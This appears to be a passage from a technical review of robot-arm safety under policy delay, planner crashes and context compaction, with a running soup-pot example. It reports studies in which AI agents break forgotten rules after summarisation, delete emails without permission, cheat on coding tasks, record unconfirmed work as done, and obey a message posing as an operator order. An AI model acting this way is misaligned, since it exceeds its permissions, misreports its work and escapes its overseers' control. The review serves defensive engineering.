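Unlike a wall, a person can keep moving after the arm has stopped and bump into the pot. If *S* excludes all contact and people may walk anywhere the arm can reach, the recoverable set is empty, because no backup controller can prevent contact forever. The builder has to prove something weaker, for example that the arm will have stopped by the time anyone touches it. The 0.26 s in the last row of the table is for this weaker goal.

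The mathematical results are also harder to apply when a machine touches objects. Jagtap and colleagues assume that a small change in the machine's state causes only a limited change in how it moves, but once a pot touches a counter, moving it another millimetre can produce a large force. Holding the last command is risky during contact too. An arm that is pushing a stuck drawer with constant force when its computer restarts will keep pushing, and will lurch forward if the drawer gives way. A model can include contact, but its builder then has to know the stiffness and friction of whatever the robot touches, which is much more realistic for one machine tool than for a kitchen.

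### When the planner is running but has lost its context

The Simplex proofs apply whatever commands the main controller sends, even if that controller is a planner that has lost all record of the job. If the other assumptions hold, the planner can't drive the pot into the obstacle.

But the proofs protect only the limits written into *S*. If *S* covers only obstacles and speed, the planner can take the soup to the sink or carry it across the line in front of the cook, and the decision module will approve each command. The proofs also don't guarantee that the soup arrives. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module could achieve safety trivially by rejecting every new plan, so an arm that holds the pot and never delivers it would satisfy their safety theorem.

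The cook's rule that the pot must not be beyond the line while someone is there could become part of *S*. This would require a detector for people, and the arm would have to approach the line slowly enough to stop before it. But if somebody walks up when the pot is already across, the state becomes inadmissible without any error by the arm, and the induction fails. The builder would have to reword the rule, perhaps to require the arm to stop within 25 cm when a person appears.

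Zheng and colleagues consider writing such rules a major bottleneck. An instruction like "maintain a safe distance" becomes precise only once someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the mode of operation. A language model can propose a formal version, but it may leave out an exception and still produce a valid formula, so they want independent checks and human review. There may be little time for either when a cook gives a spoken rule in the middle of a job.

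A proof may also fail to cover repeated actions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a computer that keeps a record of completed critical tasks in memory that survives a restart. After restarting, it reruns any task not recorded as complete. If the computer restarts after finishing a task but before saving the record, it runs that task again. The paper assumes that this does no harm, which is reasonable for its tasks, such as calculating a motor command from the latest sensor readings. The assumption fails for a task such as filling a bowl with soup, because repeating it would make the bowl overflow.

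## Experiments with late and missing commands

Commands from a learned policy often arrive late because a large model computes actions more slowly than the joints need them. Researchers have run many experiments on this delay, mostly to make robots faster and smoother, but the results also show how a robot behaves in the first second after its policy fails.

### How a buffer hides both delay and failure

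A robot can carry out one action chunk while the policy computes the next. Policies from Physical Intelligence produce 50 actions at a time, enough for one second of motion. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) describes how its open-source robot library, LeRobot, uses such chunks. A client program on the robot carries out queued actions one by one. When the queue falls below a set fraction of its full length, the client sends new camera images to the server that runs the policy. The robot keeps moving on the remaining actions, and the client merges the new chunk into the queue when it arrives. In Hugging Face's tests, the robot finished tasks in about half the time it took when it waited for each chunk.

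The queue looks the same whether the next chunk is late or will never come. If the policy crashes just after delivering a one-second chunk, the robot keeps moving for another second as if the policy were still working. The arm with the pot would travel 50 cm in that time, and nothing would adapt its motion to events. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes that if something disturbs the robot mid-chunk, only the motor controllers respond, and they hold the commanded positions "whether or not that is appropriate".

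### How much delay a buffer can cover

*vla.simd* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026) derives the conditions for never running out of actions. Let *H* be the number of usable actions in a chunk and *d* the delay before a chunk arrives, both in control steps. The policy starts a new computation every *s* steps and finishes each one before starting the next, so *s* ≥ *d*.

If the robot plays a late chunk from its first action, the chunk lasts *H* steps and the next one arrives after *s* steps. The robot therefore needs *s* ≤ *H*, which is possible only if *d* ≤ *H*.

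If the robot skips outdated actions, it discards the first *d* actions. The remaining *H* − *d* actions have to last for *s* steps, so *s* ≤ *H* − *d*. Since *s* is at least *d*, this is possible only if 2*d* ≤ *H*.

The table shows how these conditions apply to a robot that carries out 20 actions a second (20 Hz) and receives 20 in each chunk, assuming the policy starts each computation as soon as it finishes the last.

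| Delay | *d* | Late chunk played from its start | Outdated actions skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4 | Moves continuously | Moves continuously |
| 0.5 s | 10 | Moves continuously | Moves continuously, with nothing to spare |
| 0.6 s | 12 | Moves continuously | Moves for 0.4 s, then waits 0.2 s |
| 1.1 s | 22 | Moves for 1 s, then waits 0.1 s | Never moves, as every action is outdated on arrival |

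Playing each chunk from its start covers longer delays, but the actions no longer match the robot's position. After a delay of 0.6 s, the pot is 30 cm past where the camera saw it. If the actions are target positions, the first one may send the arm backwards.

Skipping outdated actions also shortens how long the arm keeps moving after a crash. With a delay of 0.4 s, a chunk has 12 actions left when it arrives, enough to move the pot 30 cm. If the arm ran the whole chunk, it would move the pot 50 cm.

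These conditions assume a fixed delay. Nguyen and colleagues used median computing times in their calculations, but they warn that uninterrupted motion depends on the slowest responses and on the whole path from camera to motor. When they ran a policy on a real arm, communication added about 0.5 s to each request with one computer and 1 s with another. A small Raspberry Pi computer also slowed as it heated up, from 41 actions a second when cool to 33.5 after 90 s of continuous work. The robot needed 30 actions a second.

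A longer chunk covers a longer delay, but the policy then has to predict further ahead. In *When to Switch*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that errors concentrate where the robot switches from one part of a task to the next, such as from approaching an object to grasping it, and that these errors grow sharply with chunk length. A longer chunk also lets the robot travel further after the controller crashes. With a two-second chunk, the robot could carry the pot the full metre to the obstacle.

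### Real robots with added delay

Consecutive chunks also have to be compatible. If the current chunk moves the pot around the left side of an obstacle and the next moves it around the right, switching between them midway jerks the arm, and averaging them sends the pot straight at the obstacle.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced *real-time chunking* to solve this. While the policy computes a new chunk, the robot carries out *d* more actions from the old one. The method therefore fixes the first *d* actions of the new chunk to those values, and the policy fills in the rest so that the motion continues smoothly. The old chunk influences later actions less and less, so the policy can still respond to new images. The method needs *d* ≤ *s* ≤ *H* − *d*, the same condition as for skipping outdated actions. Hugging Face's *LeRobot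 documentation* shows how to use the method in the LeRobot library.

Black and colleagues tested the method on two-armed robots with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The 480 runs took 28 hours of robot time. Each chunk had 50 actions, one per 20 ms step. The normal delay was about 6 steps, and an extra 100 or 200 ms raised it to about 11 or 16. With real-time chunking, the robots worked equally fast at all three delays. When they paused between chunks instead, they became steadily slower as the delay grew.

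Averaging overlapping chunks failed completely with either added delay, making the arms oscillate so strongly that they set off the robot's protective stop. The buffer still held actions, since 50 are more than enough for a delay of 16 steps. The robot's own safety function worked well here because it stopped the arms whatever the cause of the shaking. But an arm shaking this hard would probably have spilled the soup before it stopped.

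Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveVLN*, measured how long a robot pauses when its buffer runs out. A humanoid robot followed directions through an office, such as walking to a green chair, while a remote server chose its movements. With the original software, the robot waited 1.09 s on average after its buffer ran out. It paused about nine times per trip and spent 10.6 of 34.9 s waiting.

Their replacement computes the next actions while the robot moves. It commits the robot only to the actions needed to cover the expected delay plus a margin, which they call a *guard buffer*, and can still revise the rest. The average wait fell to 0.16 s. The robot stopped within 2 m of its goal in 12 of 40 runs with each version, so the shorter waits saved time but did not raise the success rate. The task was a walk across an office, where standing still does little harm.

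When an action misses its deadline, the replacement also has the robot take one backup step, checked in advance, if that step covers the wait. Otherwise, the robot stops. The published results do not show how often the robot used this rule.

Pauses do more harm when objects are moving. Bansal, He and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, ran ten real arms from one server. Old chunks and empty queues hurt performance more when the arms picked toy bricks off a turntable than when they sorted stationary bricks. In simulations where every robot needed frequent updates, robots had no action to carry out in about 1% of control steps when two shared the server and about 37% when ten did. An empty queue may therefore mean only that the server is busy. The client can wait to find out, but the arm with the pot has less than two seconds before it must brake.

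*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) tested the longest added delay in these experiments, 1 s. A robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box, with ten trials per condition. One system ran its large model remotely but processed camera images and generated actions on a computer near the robot. With the added delay, it succeeded in eight trials when the target stayed still and seven when the target moved by up to 10 cm. A competing method succeeded in ten and nine trials without the added delay, but in none with it. Ten trials are few, but the difference is large and suggests that keeping part of the policy close to the robot helps it tolerate delay.

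### Delay with an unfamiliar camera view

Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, tested whether delay is more dangerous when the camera has moved. A simulated arm had to put a bowl on a plate in ten arrangements. They combined four camera angles with five delays from 0 to 400 ms and ran 200 episodes for each combination, or 4,000 in total. An episode counted as a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on one or on the table with more than 150 N. The force limit was one and a half times the largest force in normal trial runs.

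| Camera | Delay | Successful episodes | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | None | 97% | 4.5% |
| As in training | 400 ms | 92% | 8% |
| Rotated by 60° | None | 57% | 21.5% |
| Rotated by 60° | 400 ms | 6% | 58.5% |

The delay raised the violation rate by 3.5 percentage points with the familiar view and by 37 with the rotated one. In one arrangement, the robot completed the task safely with either the delay or the rotated view alone, but with both it swept across the table, knocked a second bowl 19 cm and pressed on the table with 201 N, about the weight of 20 kg.

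The robot never ran out of actions, because it used fewer than 20 of the 50 in each chunk. The harm came from acting on old images. Consecutive chunks disagreed about twice as much when the camera was rotated, which may explain why old chunks were worse. But among episodes with the same camera angle, this disagreement did not predict which ones the delay would harm, so it would make a poor alarm by itself.

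The study covers one policy in simulation, without real-time chunking, and a 60° camera rotation is large. It is still a good reason to test delays and camera changes together, because the 400 ms delay seemed almost harmless with the familiar view alone.

### Clients that reject old commands

The client can also refuse commands that arrive too late. In *ChunkVLA-AM*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an arm that moves blocks that stand in for 3D-printed parts. A remote server sends actions in chunks of eight, and the arm carries out the whole chunk before the camera takes a new image. The client rejects outdated chunks, timed-out responses, any command that arrives after an emergency stop, and movements that would leave the permitted workspace. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the chunk and either requests a new one or halts, depending on its settings.

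Each action moves the arm at most 5 mm along each axis, so the arm can travel no more than 4 cm along an axis after the server fails. The arm succeeded in 39 of 42 trials, and in the other three the block toppled when the gripper released it. These results show that the system can complete the task, but the trials did not measure rejections, so they don't show how well the client handles late responses.

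An age limit matters most after a long outage. If the network delayed a chunk by 20 s, a client that plays every late chunk from its start would still run it, and the arm would make a movement planned before the cook walked in. A client that skips outdated actions would discard the whole chunk.

Old actions can also remain on the robot itself. Hugging Face describes a mode for long recordings that keeps the action queue from one episode to the next. This makes sense when the robot continues without a reset, but after a failure the client should empty the queue before accepting new actions.

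### Freezing, slowing down or holding force

When the buffer runs out, the client must still send a command. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a test of simulated robots, it repeats the last action of the latest chunk. This stops the robot if the action is a position, but not if it is a speed.

*Freezing* means holding the last position, which is simple but can be abrupt. At 20 Hz, the pot's target position advances 2.5 cm with each action. If the target stops, an arm that follows it exactly has to slow from 0.5 m/s to rest in one 50 ms step. That is a braking rate of 10 m/s², the same as in the category 0 stop that spilled the soup.

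When an arm stops, its gripper also has to keep hold of anything it is carrying. *Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for laboratory robots whose client holds the arm's joints still after 6 or 20 failed calls to the policy but leaves the gripper open. This is harmless in a simulation, but a real arm would drop what it was holding.

*Slowing down along the path* avoids the jolt. The client carries out the remaining actions at a falling speed, so the arm follows the same path and stops before the end. Braking at 0.5 m/s² takes 25 cm, so the client has to start slowing when ten actions are left. That leaves the other ten actions of a 20-action chunk to cover the delay. A client that skips outdated actions can then cover a delay of at most 0.25 s without slowing, down from 0.5 s. Hard braking at 2 m/s² takes only three actions and allows a delay of 0.4 s. If a new chunk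 arrives while the arm is slowing, the arm can speed up again.

This method still relies on a path computed from an old image, so the robot needs separate obstacle detection. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a braking manoeuvre that engineers verify in advance as the first fallback, followed by backing up, replanning and calling a person. These fallbacks start when the software can find no safe action. A builder would have to make them start when the policy stops sending commands as well.

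*Holding force* matters when the robot is gripping or pressing on something. The gripper should keep squeezing the pot while the arm's joints hold their position. If an arm is pressing a lid shut, holding its position could make the force rise sharply, and holding the force could make the arm lurch. Easing off gradually may be safer than either. None of these studies compared the options on the same robot with the same load.

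### When the policy never returns

The delay experiments show that a robot can work well with delays of a few tenths of a second, and in one small test a full second, if its buffer is long enough and consecutive chunks join smoothly. They provide much less evidence about a policy that has crashed for good, because the next chunk always arrived eventually. None of them tested a permanent policy shutdown while an arm was carrying something.

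The closest test, reported in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), cut off one of a real robot's cameras partway through a task and did not restore it. A separate model generated substitute images, and the robot finished the task. But the policy controlling the robot was still running and could use a second camera on the robot's wrist.

It is therefore unknown how often the last action of a chunk leaves a robot in a position it can hold, or how a policy behaves when it resumes control of an arm that has stood still for 20 s. Black and colleagues note that even short pauses between chunks make the robot's motion differ from what the policy learned in training, so a long pause could also cause problems.

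Hugging Face's server normally ignores new images if the robot's joints have hardly moved since the last images it used. A frozen arm doesn't move, so the client has to mark its request as one that the server must process. Otherwise, the server could ignore the images even if a person had stepped in front of the pot.

All of these experiments delayed the policy or the link to it. If only the planner crashes, the policy can keep the buffer full, so no rule that acts on an empty buffer will stop the arm.

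## Experiments on what models forget when their context is shortened

A planner that loses only part of its context keeps sending commands on time, so neither a watchdog nor an empty buffer reveals the loss. Researchers have measured this kind of forgetting in software agents (language models that send emails, query databases or write code), but none of these experiments shortened a planner's context while a robot was moving. Robot planners probably forget in similar ways, because they are the same kind of model. The consequences are harder to predict, because a coding agent can recover lost information by rereading its files, while a robot in a kitchen has to look around.

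### A rule that disappears in one summary

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens to a rule when a model summarises the text that contains it. In each session, the agent first received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. It then worked through a long series of harmless tasks. Finally, it received a request that conflicted with the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's action had the forbidden effect.

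The study covered seven models and nine rules in 1,323 sessions. No model broke a rule with the full history in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received a rule did what it forbade 47% of the time, so one compaction undid almost two-thirds of the rules' effect.

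The agents never broke the rule in the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, but they broke it 38% of the time in the 315 sessions where the summary left it out. Some of these sessions contained text planted to disrupt the summary. In a cleaner test, Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, and GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time. When Chen restored the rule, the rate returned to zero.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue from it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions after its own summaries and in 53% after DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% after its own summaries and in 13% after GLM's. Each pairing had only 15 sessions, but the differences are large. The model that continued the session also mattered, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules in only a third of sessions after DeepSeek's summaries. A builder who switches to a cheaper model for a robot's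 summaries should test the planner again, even if the planner has not changed.

Compaction increased violations of local rules far more than violations of general safety norms. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that an organisation had made up, such as a spending limit. They rose by 6 points for norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, probably because models learn these norms in training and don't need the reminder. The cook's rule about the line on the floor is also local. A planner that has forgotten it might still refuse to pour soup on someone, but nothing in its training would make it stop at that line.

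A rule stayed just as effective when it was in the system message, which the software preserved, but violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was an ordinary user instruction. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### Task scores hold up because progress is on disk

An agent can lose rules without getting worse at its task. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents long jobs, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and triggered compaction at context sizes from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored about 0.60 at reproducing papers with late compaction and 0.38 with early compaction.

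A shorter context can improve performance. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), GLM 5.1 solved 50% of a set of command-line tasks with its full context and 54% when compaction kept the context to about 16,000 tokens. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports gains for GPT-5.4 on data analysis, but some weaker agents got stuck more often. In one group, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%.

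The instructions for rebuilding a program contained three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included a request for constraints that should persist, the first summary was missing about one of the rules on average, and the tenth was missing about two.

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's files, which store its progress and which it can reread after compaction. The rules, however, exist only in the context. The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where the summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

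In the program-building runs, the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so these results do not show that forgetting caused the cheating. Chen's hand-edited summaries are much better evidence that a missing rule changes behaviour.

A robot can recover some information without having saved it to disk. A pot on the kitchen counter, for example, shows that the trip to bring it there is finished. But other people move things in a kitchen, and the camera sees only part of it. The joint controller can report the arm's position and current command. Neither source holds the cook's instructions, so the builder has to provide storage for them, such as the files in which Syarubany and colleagues kept their robot's shopping list and history.

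Storage helps only if the planner uses it well. Salle and colleagues saved the whole history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve the scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. A short list of open steps and current rules is probably more useful to a robot planner than a complete transcript. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives some support for this. Its robot planner skipped fewer steps when it kept a running text that summarized finished stages and described the current and next ones in detail.

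When the record of progress fails too, agents repeat work. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a configuration error made 98.3% of full summaries fail. The agents redid finished work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that after compaction, agents more often kept acting when the task was already complete. Repetition matters more for a robot, which may salt a soup twice, than for an agent that loses a few seconds repeating a file search.

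A summary can also include progress that never happened. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) reports that summaries in the coding tool Claude Code recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, and that later sessions accepted these without checking. The equivalent on the arm would be a summary that lists a delivery as completed when a safety stop had cut the trip short.

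### Why the measured losses differ

Two other studies counted how many rules remain after compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted single instructions into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. Their test suite is called CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version). In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) repeatedly compacted the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, halving the length each time.

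| Study | Rules tested | Share left after one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One instruction in a history of about 100,000 tokens | 17% on average |
| Chen | One rule at the start of a session | 22% (18 of 81 sessions) |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in 20 instruction files | 53%, and 10% after five rounds |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding programs | Three rules in the task description | About 69% |
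| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 269 instructions from users | 81% |

Much of the difference comes from which instructions the researchers counted. Many instructions in the real sessions describe the product, and a summariser needs them to continue the work, whereas those Wang and colleagues inserted were unrelated to the surrounding text. The amount of compression also varied, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short.

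In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98% of the instructions, depending partly on the kind of history. Retention was as high as 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew longer. Instructions near the end usually survived more often than those at the beginning, so a rule that the cook states in the first minute is at greater risk than a recent one. Marking an instruction as an important constraint helped a little, raising its survival from 9% to 22% with one summariser and from 24% to 38% with another.

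No single figure in the table is a good estimate for a kitchen robot. But even in the best result, one instruction in five disappears, so a builder should assume that any spoken rule can be lost.

A rule can also survive in a weaker form. People who checked a sample of Zerhoudi and colleagues' results judged that 28% of the rules the automatic test had counted as preserved were weakened, mostly because a qualifier was missing. If the cook's rule lost the qualifier "while someone is there", the arm would never cross the line and so could not deliver the soup to the counter.

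### Prohibitions that fade while still in the context

A model may stop following a rule that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a long debugging task with eight formatting rules. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number in every reply.

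Gamage's explanation is that the rule has to compete with more and more text for the model's attention. A required phrase also appears in each of the model's replies, which may act as a reminder, but following a rule against bullet points adds no such reminder to the text.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points, while Mistral's compliance with a ban on the first person stayed at 97% or higher. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. Models have a strong habit of writing bullet points, but a planner has no comparable habit of crossing lines on kitchen floors. Once a bullet point appears in the history, the model may also copy it.

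Chen found no violations without compaction, which seems to contradict this, but the uncompressed test that Chen used to rule out an effect of length had only 5,900 tokens, while Gamage's sessions reached about 35,000. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a failure closer to Gamage's, in which an agent obeys a safety constraint stated recently but overlooks it when it appears only earlier in the history. The planner may therefore break the cook's rule even if its context window is large enough to avoid compaction.

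### Putting the rules back

The simplest remedy, which Chen calls *constraint pinning*, is to keep the rules outside the part that the model summarises. The software copies each rule word for word into a protected list and inserts the list after every compaction. Pinning cut violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the original history.

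Wang and colleagues got a less complete result. Prompted by a real incident in which an agent deleted emails without permission, they asked an agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 afterwards. Repeating the rule in the next message reduced this to 13. In at least one session, the summary had replaced the request for suggestions with a task of deleting spam, which would have conflicted with a restated rule. A robot should therefore probably store the cook's original request together with the rule.

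Someone or something also has to recognise the rule. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list. The list kept 90 to 95% of the instructions. When another model received the list along with the summary, it chose the right action 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing because each question had two options.

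Safety rules are harder for a model to recognise when they are stated as facts than as commands. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules in different forms. GPT-5.4-mini recognised all the commands as safety rules, but only 62% of plain statements such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", which has the same form as "the soup is hot". Recognition rose to 90% when the model judged whether forgetting a statement could make some action unsafe. Their system keeps every rule it recognises unchanged, and in the experiment it preserved 96% of them over five rounds. If the rules don't fit in the available space, the system reports the result as unsafe instead of dropping some. A robot could respond to such a report by putting the pot down and asking.

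The system also needs a way to change pinned rules. When Chen inserted a message posing as a new order from the operator, agents broke the pinned rule 17% of the time. A label stating that ordinary messages could not override the rule reduced this to 10%. In a kitchen, the cook may have a good reason to lift a rule, but a visitor may also try to, and the planner can't reliably tell from text alone which of them is asking.

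Gamage also recommends repeating prohibitions every 7 to 10 turns, depending on the model, but did not test whether this works.

Another option is to check the summary before using it. In *Slipstream*, Chen and colleagues let the agent continue with its old context while another process writes the summary. A judging model then compares the summary with the steps the agent has taken in the meantime. This also avoids pausing the agent while the summary is written, which took up 26 to 44% of total running time in their tests. Between 88% and 100% of summary errors showed up within three steps, so a short comparison can catch most of them. But it could miss the loss of a rule that none of those steps needed, such as the cook's rule about the line if the arm is stirring when the comparison runs.

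### Limits that do not depend on the context

All of these remedies still rely on the planner to obey the rule. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using a robot arm, mostly in simulation. A language model wrote the code that controlled the arm, and each task included an obstacle that the arm must not touch. The model identified the obstacle and restated the rule, but the arm usually hit the obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra, the arm left the obstacle undisturbed in 34% of runs.

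Xu and colleagues then added software that stores the obstacle's position outside the model's context. The model proposes a route, and the software rejects it if the gripper or the object it is holding would enter the space around the obstacle. A second addition helps the model choose a side from which to grasp. With both additions, the arm left the obstacle undisturbed in 92% of runs, and task success rose from 50% to 81%. The prompt had contained the rule from the start, so repeating it would probably have changed little.

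The obstacle stays in the external check however long the conversation grows. Even with the check in place, the arm moved the obstacle in 8% of runs, and the check covers only what the software can measure. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) makes a compatible recommendation for software agents, which is to shorten ordinary history freely but keep prohibitions, stopping conditions and confirmation requirements as permanent control state.

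The arm's decision module can enforce limits in the same way, but it is still worth re-inserting the rules into the planner's context. Without the rule about the line, the planner will keep proposing the same blocked trip instead of waiting for the cook to move or choosing another route. Rules that no sensor can check, such as those about which guest has a nut allergy, depend entirely on the stored text.

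### What the arm can sense again

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for planners of simulated robots, separates the physical state from the task state. The physical state includes where objects are and what a robot is holding. The task state consists of the goals, their priority, what is finished, and the rules that users have given. A robot has to remember the task state, whereas it can observe the physical state, though its cameras may miss an object. Even the strongest models failed many of the undisturbed tasks, but the tests do not separate forgetting from other planning errors.

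This distinction helps a builder decide what to store. The table shows what could go wrong when the arm's planner forgets each kind of fact, and how to guard against it.

| Forgotten fact | What the sensors show | Likely mistake | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper is holding a pot | Closed fingers and a weight | Opening the gripper to pick up something else | Check the gripper before each new action |
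| The liquid is hot | A pot of liquid, unless there is a thermometer | Handing the pot to someone without a warning | A thermometer, or a stored "hot" label |
| The cook asked the arm to wait | A person nearby | Setting off again | A hold stored below the planner |
| A stop interrupted the last movement | The arm's present position | Treating the delivery as complete | Confirm the result before recording it |

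Until the arm has a thermometer, the software should treat any pot from the stove as hot, because if the pot is cool, the only harm is an unnecessary warning.

No sensor can recover the request to wait. It is safest to store it in the lower layer as a hold that blocks movement until the cook releases it, so that neither compaction nor a restart of the planner can erase it. The planner should be able to turn the hold on but not off, because a planner that has lost the request could turn it off too early.

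## Evidence on resuming an interrupted task

Before it orders any movement, a planner that restarts while the arm is holding the pot has to work out how much of the job was done. Even a complete stored history can mislead it, because the pot, the soup or the people nearby may have changed since the last entry. Most studies of resuming a task concern software agents, whose files a computer can restore exactly. The smaller number that used robots are more helpful on how to check a record against a real scene.

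### Why replaying a log is unsafe

A database can recover from a crash by loading a saved copy of its data and repeating every later change from a log. A robot in a kitchen can't recover this way, because loading saved data doesn't return the food and equipment to their earlier state. If the last log entry is "pour 200 ml of soup into the bowl" and the arm repeats it, the bowl receives 400 ml. If the entry is "grip the pot" and somebody has moved the pot, the gripper misses it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cap that slips while a robot is opening a vial. Moving the arm back to its earlier pose doesn't put the cap back.

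Learned policies can make a similar mistake without a log. In robot trials described in *PRTS* (2026), people moved objects or undid finished steps during a task. The policy π0 largely ignored the changes and continued its usual sequence of movements. These were demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

An action is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Whether an action is idempotent depends partly on how the builder words the command.

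| Command | Effect of repeating it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a fixed position | None, if the path is still clear | The path |
| Close the gripper | None, if it is still holding the same object | The gripper's width and load |
| Move 10 cm forward | The arm ends up 10 cm too far | The arm's present position |
| Pour 200 ml into the bowl | The bowl may overflow | The bowl's weight |
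| Add a spoon of salt | The soup is too salty | No ordinary sensor can tell |

A builder can make some commands safer to repeat by specifying a result instead of a change. If the bowl stands on a scale, repeating "Fill the bowl until it holds 200 ml" adds nothing to a full bowl, but it will refill the bowl if a guest has eaten half. A command to add salt can't be made safer this way unless the arm takes the salt from a container it can weigh.

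*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often software agents repeat a finished action. The study used two small language models, and no robot, to carry out business tasks such as renewing a subscription. In the main test, the action succeeded but the connection dropped before the agent received the confirmation. The agents completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but 47% of those same tasks after a lost confirmation. Simply retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials, and in every trial of five tasks where the receiving system had no way to block a repeat.

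One remedy was an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies an operation so that the receiving system can ignore a second copy. The agents caused no duplicates in the three of the twelve tasks that supported these keys. The arm's lower layer could keep a list of such labels. Each label would have to come from the job and step number, because a restarted planner would otherwise give the same pour a new label. A refused label should also trigger a check of the bowl, since the first pour may have stopped halfway.

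### What a checkpoint has to hold

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of state from which work can resume. For the arm, it needs at least the following entries.

| Entry | Example | Use after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Step begun | Step 4: carry the pot to the counter | Shows which action may be half finished |
| Step confirmed | Step 3: lift the pot, confirmed by a weight of 3.4 kg | Shows what the arm need not repeat |
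| Object held | The pot, full and hot | Keeps the gripper closed and the warning in force |
| Rules in force | "Do not cross the line while someone is there" | Restores instructions that no sensor can supply |
| Time and pose | 12:03:14, with all joint angles | Shows how old the record is and how far the arm has moved since |

The record should contain the rules in the cook's own words, not a summary.

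Each step needs two entries in the record: the *intent*, which the software writes before the motion starts, and the *confirmation*, which it writes after a measurement shows that the motion had its intended effect. The table shows what a restarted planner would conclude about a pour from both entries or only one.

| When the failure happens | Intent before, confirmation after | One entry, written after | One entry, written before |
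|---|---|---|---|
| Just before pouring | Begun but unconfirmed: look | Not done: pours, correctly | Done: the bowl stays empty |
| During pouring | Begun but unconfirmed: look | Not done: pours too much | Done: the bowl stays half full |
| After pouring, before the next entry | Begun but unconfirmed: look | Not done: pours a second time | Done, correctly |

With one entry, the planner is wrong in two of the three cases and gets no warning, whereas a second entry shows that it has to check what happened. The Robot Orchestrator corresponds to the last column because it crosses off each step when authorising it, so it may leave a step unfinished if it crashes and then relies on that mark.

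Checking whether an action took effect matters more than writing the second journal entry. Sah and colleagues tested one method that kept a local journal of actions but could not query the outside system. It caused duplicates in 52% of trials, almost as many as simple retrying, because a journal can't show whether an unconfirmed action took effect. A robot can often find out, for example by weighing the bowl.

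The intent has to be in permanent storage before the lower layer starts the motion, and the confirmation should rest on a measured result. After a robot transfers a sample, Gao and colleagues would have it record the sample's identity, the measured quantity and whether the transfer is complete. For the trip to the counter, the controller could confirm success if the camera shows the pot on the counter and the gripper no longer carries its weight. A "trajectory finished" status would not be enough, because the pot may have slipped on the way.

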